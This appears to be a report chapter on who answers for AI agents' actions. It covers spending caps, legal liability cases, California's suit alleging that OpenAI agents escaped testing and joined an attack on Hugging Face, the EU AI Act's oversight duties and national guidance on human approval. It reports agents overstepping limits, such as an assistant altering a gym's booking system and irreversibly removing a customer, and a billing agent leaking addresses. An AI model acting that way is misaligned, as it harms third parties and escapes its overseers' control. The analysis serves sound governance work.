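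Another objection is that an agent can do a lot of harm through small actions that each stay within the limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and it had lost money by the end of the month. No single sale was large enough for a sensible cap to block.

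The EU markets regulator, ESMA, says in a briefing (copy published by the Dutch regulator AFM) that when a trading firm's software splits a large order into small ones, the firm must check the running total as well as each small order. Checking the total would also catch software stuck in a loop, as Knight Capital's was.

A running total helps the billing company too. With a limit of $100 per refund and no other cap, 500 refunds of $90 would cost $45,000. A daily limit of $1,000 would block the twelfth $90 refund each day. But an agent that stayed just under that limit could still pay out almost $250,000 over 250 working days, so the company also needs a monthly limit, and perhaps one for each customer. It should also compare the totals with results. Comparing sales with costs would have exposed the vending machine's losses within days.

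A company can't use totals to catch harm that it doesn't measure. Suppose the billing agent is allowed to send 20 emails a day and includes one customer's address in each of 15 emails to other customers. The count is under the cap and looks normal, so the company will learn of the disclosures only if somebody reads the emails or a customer complains.

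## Who answers for an action no person approved

If the billing agent puts other customers' addresses into 15 emails and stays under its daily cap, nobody at the company has approved any of the disclosures. Someone is still responsible, but the word has three meanings here, and each can apply to a different person.

### Causing, explaining and paying

Causal responsibility belongs to whoever or whatever caused an outcome. Accountability is the duty to explain the outcome and answer questions about it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty.

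| Question | Answer for the 15 emails |
|---|---|
| Who caused the disclosures? | The agent wrote the emails, an engineer gave it access to both customer records and email, and nobody wrote a rule against quoting one customer's details to another |
| Who must explain them? | The agent's owner to the company's managers, and the company to its customers and any regulator |
| Who pays? | The company, which may recover part of the cost from the agent's supplier |

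The agent is one of the causes, but it has no money, and its account of its own conduct may be false. A company can fail at one kind of responsibility separately from the others, as OpenAI did when it knew about the Medicare breach for weeks before telling the portal's owner.

Suppose the harness had shown each email to the clerk, who approved all 15. The log would list the clerk's name beside every disclosure, so the company would appear to know who has to explain them. But the clerk could say only that the emails looked fine, because nothing in them revealed that the address in each one belonged to someone else. The clerk also could not have changed what the agent was able to read.

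A company can test whether an approver had real influence by asking what a careful colleague would have done with the same information. In Anthropic's experiment, even testers who had answered few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands. If most people in the same position would have approved the action, the company will prevent very little by disciplining the person who did.

The causes may also be spread across several organisations. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user set the goal, the developer's model produced the method, and the gym's system accepted the changes. Gardhouse and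 colleagues call this the many-hands problem, in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so divided that no participant has a full view of the risk.

### How existing law treats software

Long before companies used language models, courts and legislators dealt with software actions that no person had approved, and they have generally held companies responsible for what their software does.

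The best-known recent case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel, and it argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

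Nobody at Air Canada had approved the chatbot's answer, but that didn't affect the result. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, so a company that had tested and monitored its software properly might have a better defence. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, whereas an agent can act on wrong information.

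Contract law has more specific rules. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The term covers any program that acts without a person's review, including software far simpler than today's agents. A federal law from 2000 adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the party the contract would bind.

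The purchasing agent described earlier closed a deal above $10,000 because it hadn't checked its corrected limit. The buyer would probably have to honour the deal, because it set the agent up, gave it authority to buy and let it negotiate, and the seller had no reason to doubt that authority. State law gives some relief to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software, if the software offered no chance to correct the mistake, but the company gets no such relief.

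In 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led trading software owned by a firm called B2C2 to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were an obvious mistake, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and upheld the contracts. That approach suits a program that follows fixed steps, but it could be harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, whose developer may have had no idea that it would ever negotiate for server hardware. A court might have to look instead at what the deploying company knew when it set the agent to work.

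### How contracts divide the loss

A customer or seller will usually seek compensation from the deploying company. The company may then try to make its supplier share the cost, but many software contracts limit the supplier's liability to the fees the company paid over the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month for an agent that sends $60,000 in wrong refunds. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at 12 months of fees, the company can recover at most $24,000 from the supplier, so it loses at least $36,000 unless customers return the money. It will recover nothing if the supplier can show that the agent worked as described and that the company gave it bad instructions or too much access. The cap doesn't limit what the company owes its customers, because they never agreed to it.

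IMDA, the Singapore regulator, advises companies to settle these points before deployment. It suggests that contracts cover security, performance guarantees and data protection, and that companies ask suppliers to disclose how they handle data and to log tool calls. If the contract leaves gaps, the company should reconsider whether it can accept the risk, and could, for example, restrict the agent's access to sensitive data. This is sound advice for a small customer, which can limit what the agent does even when it can't change a large supplier's terms, as is usually the case.

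Gardhouse and colleagues cite US experience of software providers passing the work of managing risk on to their users. They warn that this undermines risk management when the responsible party lacks practical control. A liability cap can have the same effect. A supplier whose loss is capped at $24,000 has little financial reason to spend $100,000 on a safeguard for that one customer, though it may have other reasons, such as its reputation.

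### California's suit against OpenAI

A contract doesn't help people who aren't party to it, such as the owner of a system that someone else's agent breaks into. Public authorities can act in such cases, and California has done so over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI left out or removed safeguards when testing experimental models, used a test environment with known flaws, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times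 during testing but has refused to give investigators the details.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

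The state filed the suit on 16 November, after an investigation. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) says the investigation began after the attack. A week later, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported only that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had explained the suit in a newsletter. No court has ruled on the allegations.

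Much of the case concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, rather than whether a particular employee should have refused a command. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Even if the state wins, the result may not apply easily to a company that buys an agent, because OpenAI developed the models, ran the agents and chose the safeguards, roles that several firms usually share.

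### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight before anything goes wrong. Article 14 covers how providers design AI systems, and Article 26 covers how deployers use them. The provider is normally the agent's supplier, and the deployer is the company that uses the agent. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify. The billing agent and most coding agents probably wouldn't.

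General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers sell them for almost any office task. Draft guidelines from the European Commission in May 2026 treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the instructions suggest that those uses are feasible. A company that uses a general office agent to rank job applicants may itself become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the design duties too.

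Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

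The deploying company must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system, keep its logs, and stop using it if a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears. For some decisions, it must also explain to the people affected what part the system played.

The list does not include approving each action, though the Act comes close to requiring this in one case. Two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Overseers need "authority" as well as "competence", so a clerk who can see a fault but isn't allowed to stop the agent wouldn't meet the requirement.

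These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

### Do these duties fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act was designed for a different kind of system. Article 14 assumes that people can understand a system's behaviour as it happens, but agents may work too fast, and in numbers too large, for anyone to follow. It also assumes that someone can safely stop the system or reverse what it did. An automatic kill switch works only if its designer foresaw the triggering event, which is difficult when an agent is in a new situation. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist once an agent has taken an irreversible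 action.

They find another weakness in the Act. It requires the provider to build in oversight measures or describe them for the deployer, but in their reading it doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to put those measures into practice. The deployer has lighter duties than the provider, even though it is closest to what the agent does. Providers also need detailed information about the underlying model, and the Act doesn't make model developers disclose enough of it. Makers of the tools that agents use mostly fall outside the Act's categories.

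A defender of the Act could answer much of this from its text. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. It does not require a person to read every step. A company could give its overseers running totals, alerts, waiting periods and a rehearsed stop procedure, and require individual approval for only a few actions. A person can also press a stop button when they see something nobody predicted, so the problem of foreseeing triggers applies mainly to automatic switches.

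The difficulty of meeting the requirement for a safe stop isn't necessarily a reason to relax the law, and may even be useful. A supplier that can't show how to halt a hiring agent without leaving applications unresolved can redesign the agent or keep it out of hiring.

The defender could point out that Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. The defender could add that it refers to deployers' freedom to organise how they implement the provider's oversight measures, which suggests that they are supposed to implement them. If a provider's instructions required a recruiter to review every rejection, a company that ignored this would then be in breach. But this argument depends on the instructions being specific, because a company told only to ensure "appropriate human oversight" would still not know what to do.

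This reply works well against the claim that the Act demands the impossible. It does little about missing information, since a flexible standard doesn't give a deploying company the facts that only the model developer or a toolmaker has. Regulators haven't yet applied the duties to agents, because the duties haven't taken effect.

### What official guidance asks companies to do

Most companies' agents fall outside the high-risk rules, so voluntary guidance may affect them sooner. On 1 May, the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced the five countries' joint guidance on agents. Singapore published a new version of its framework later that month. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added guidance for government bodies on agents.

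| Guidance | Where it wants a person's approval | Where it accepts other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand | Any high-impact action, and ones where mistakes are costly, such as system resets and deleting critical records or logs | Agreement between several agents for moderate stakes, along with monitoring, audits and reversal |
| Singapore's framework | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and others the user chooses | Automated monitoring with alerts, and audits after the fact |
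| Australian guidance for government bodies | Where the body chooses a human-in-the-loop arrangement | A human-on-the-loop arrangement |
| Australian notice after the gym booking | Agents' actions generally, especially on other people's services | None specified as a substitute |

The notice about the gym booking is the strictest, but its passage on approval comes after advice to individuals. A company with thousands of agents can't check each action as easily as a person can check one gym booking a week, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

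The list of actions that need approval is hard to keep short. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions that may need approval include sending communications and making payments. Taken literally, these examples could require a company to approve nearly everything done by an agent that answers customers. The company therefore has to decide which emails need approval, such as those that promise money or contain personal data.

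The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that high-stakes actions require approval by a person as well as agreement among several AI agents. For moderate stakes, they consider agreement among agents enough. That agreement offers less protection than it appears to if the agents use similar models, which often make the same mistakes. The agencies also want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an agent needs approval. Under this rule, a company can welcome an agent's questions but shouldn't rely on them as a safeguard.

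Singapore's framework has the most detailed advice on checking the approvers. It advises companies to track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and to look for anyone whose pattern differs sharply from their colleagues'. A high approval rate, such as Claude Code's 97%, proves little by itself. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written reason for each approval. IMDA suggests that the system refuse an action by default if nobody is available to approve it.

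All of this guidance also calls for a person or organisation to be accountable, even when no one approves individual actions. The Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to assign human accountability for outcomes and keep records that others can audit. The joint guidance tells organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, but it doesn't say how much power the accountable person should have.

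### An approver for each action or an owner for the process

A company could make people answerable in two main ways, which give those people different powers. It could require a person to approve each consequential action, or it could name an owner who answers for the whole process, including the limits on what the agent may do.

| Power | Approver of one action | Owner of the process |
|---|---|---|
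| Refuse an action before it happens | Yes | Seldom in time |
| Know the facts of the case | Sometimes | Seldom |
| See patterns across many actions | No | Yes, with good logs |
| Change the agent's keys, caps and instructions | No | Yes, if the company allows it |
| Take the agent out of service | Usually not | Yes, if the company allows it |

The argument for having an approver is that harm happens in particular cases, and only someone who looks at a case can notice what is odd about it. An owner who sets a sensible refund policy won't know that a particular customer has already received a cheque. An approver can also prevent harm that an owner might only learn from afterwards. And people may reasonably feel that a company shouldn't reject a job applicant or close an account without anyone considering the decision.

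Whether this is practical depends on which actions count as consequential. In the earlier example of a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a week, approving the 800 irreversible ones would take about seven hours at 33 seconds each. If 10% of all actions count as consequential, approving all 10,000 would take 92 hours. Even the 800 would take 67 hours a week if each decision needed five minutes of investigation. A general rule requiring approval is therefore likely to result in people approving many actions with little examination.

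Critics also object that people in these positions take the blame for systems they couldn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

The three kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties, as they did after a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators concluded that the driver's inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers contributed. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while Uber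 settled with members of Herzberg's family.

The driver was at fault and had enough control to brake. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a machine that seldom needed help, a task people do badly, and had not done enough to keep drivers alert. Someone approving an agent's actions may have even less control, because a dangerous command can look harmless even to a person paying full attention.

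Naming an owner moves accountability closer to the causes of incidents. The head of billing operations can narrow the agent's access, lower its cap or require an engineer's approval for changes to invoicing jobs, and each of these affects thousands of later actions. An owner who has to explain every incident also has a reason to make such changes. The consultancy PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, uses this arrangement for agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the use is appropriate and whether people are overseeing it properly. A risk team advises on controls, the developers build and monitor the system, and users check each draft before anyone relies on it. The work is clearly divided, but the check on every draft makes this an easy case.

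An agent's owner can also be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. *When an agent owns the work, who is responsible?*, which reports on a meeting of Canadian technology leaders, suggests that responsibility for agents will probably fall to a company's chief information officer by default. Agents often work across departments that the officer doesn't run, so the officer, like the clerk, would have to answer for results without the authority to change them.

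The owner's powers therefore matter more than the owner's title. Before accepting the role, an owner could ask for the power to refuse a deployment, change the agent's permissions, stop the agent without anyone's approval, and spend money on fixing faults. If the company won't grant these powers, whoever holds them should be accountable, such as the executive who decided to deploy the agent against the owner's advice.

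With those conditions, an owner is the better default for most actions, and approval works best as one of the controls the owner can choose. The owner would pick a few actions for approval, send each to someone who knows the system, and make sure that person has the time and information to refuse. The approver would then answer for ignoring something clearly shown in the request, and the owner would answer for anything missing from it. If the clerk approved an email because the screen didn't show whose address it contained, the head of billing operations would have to explain.
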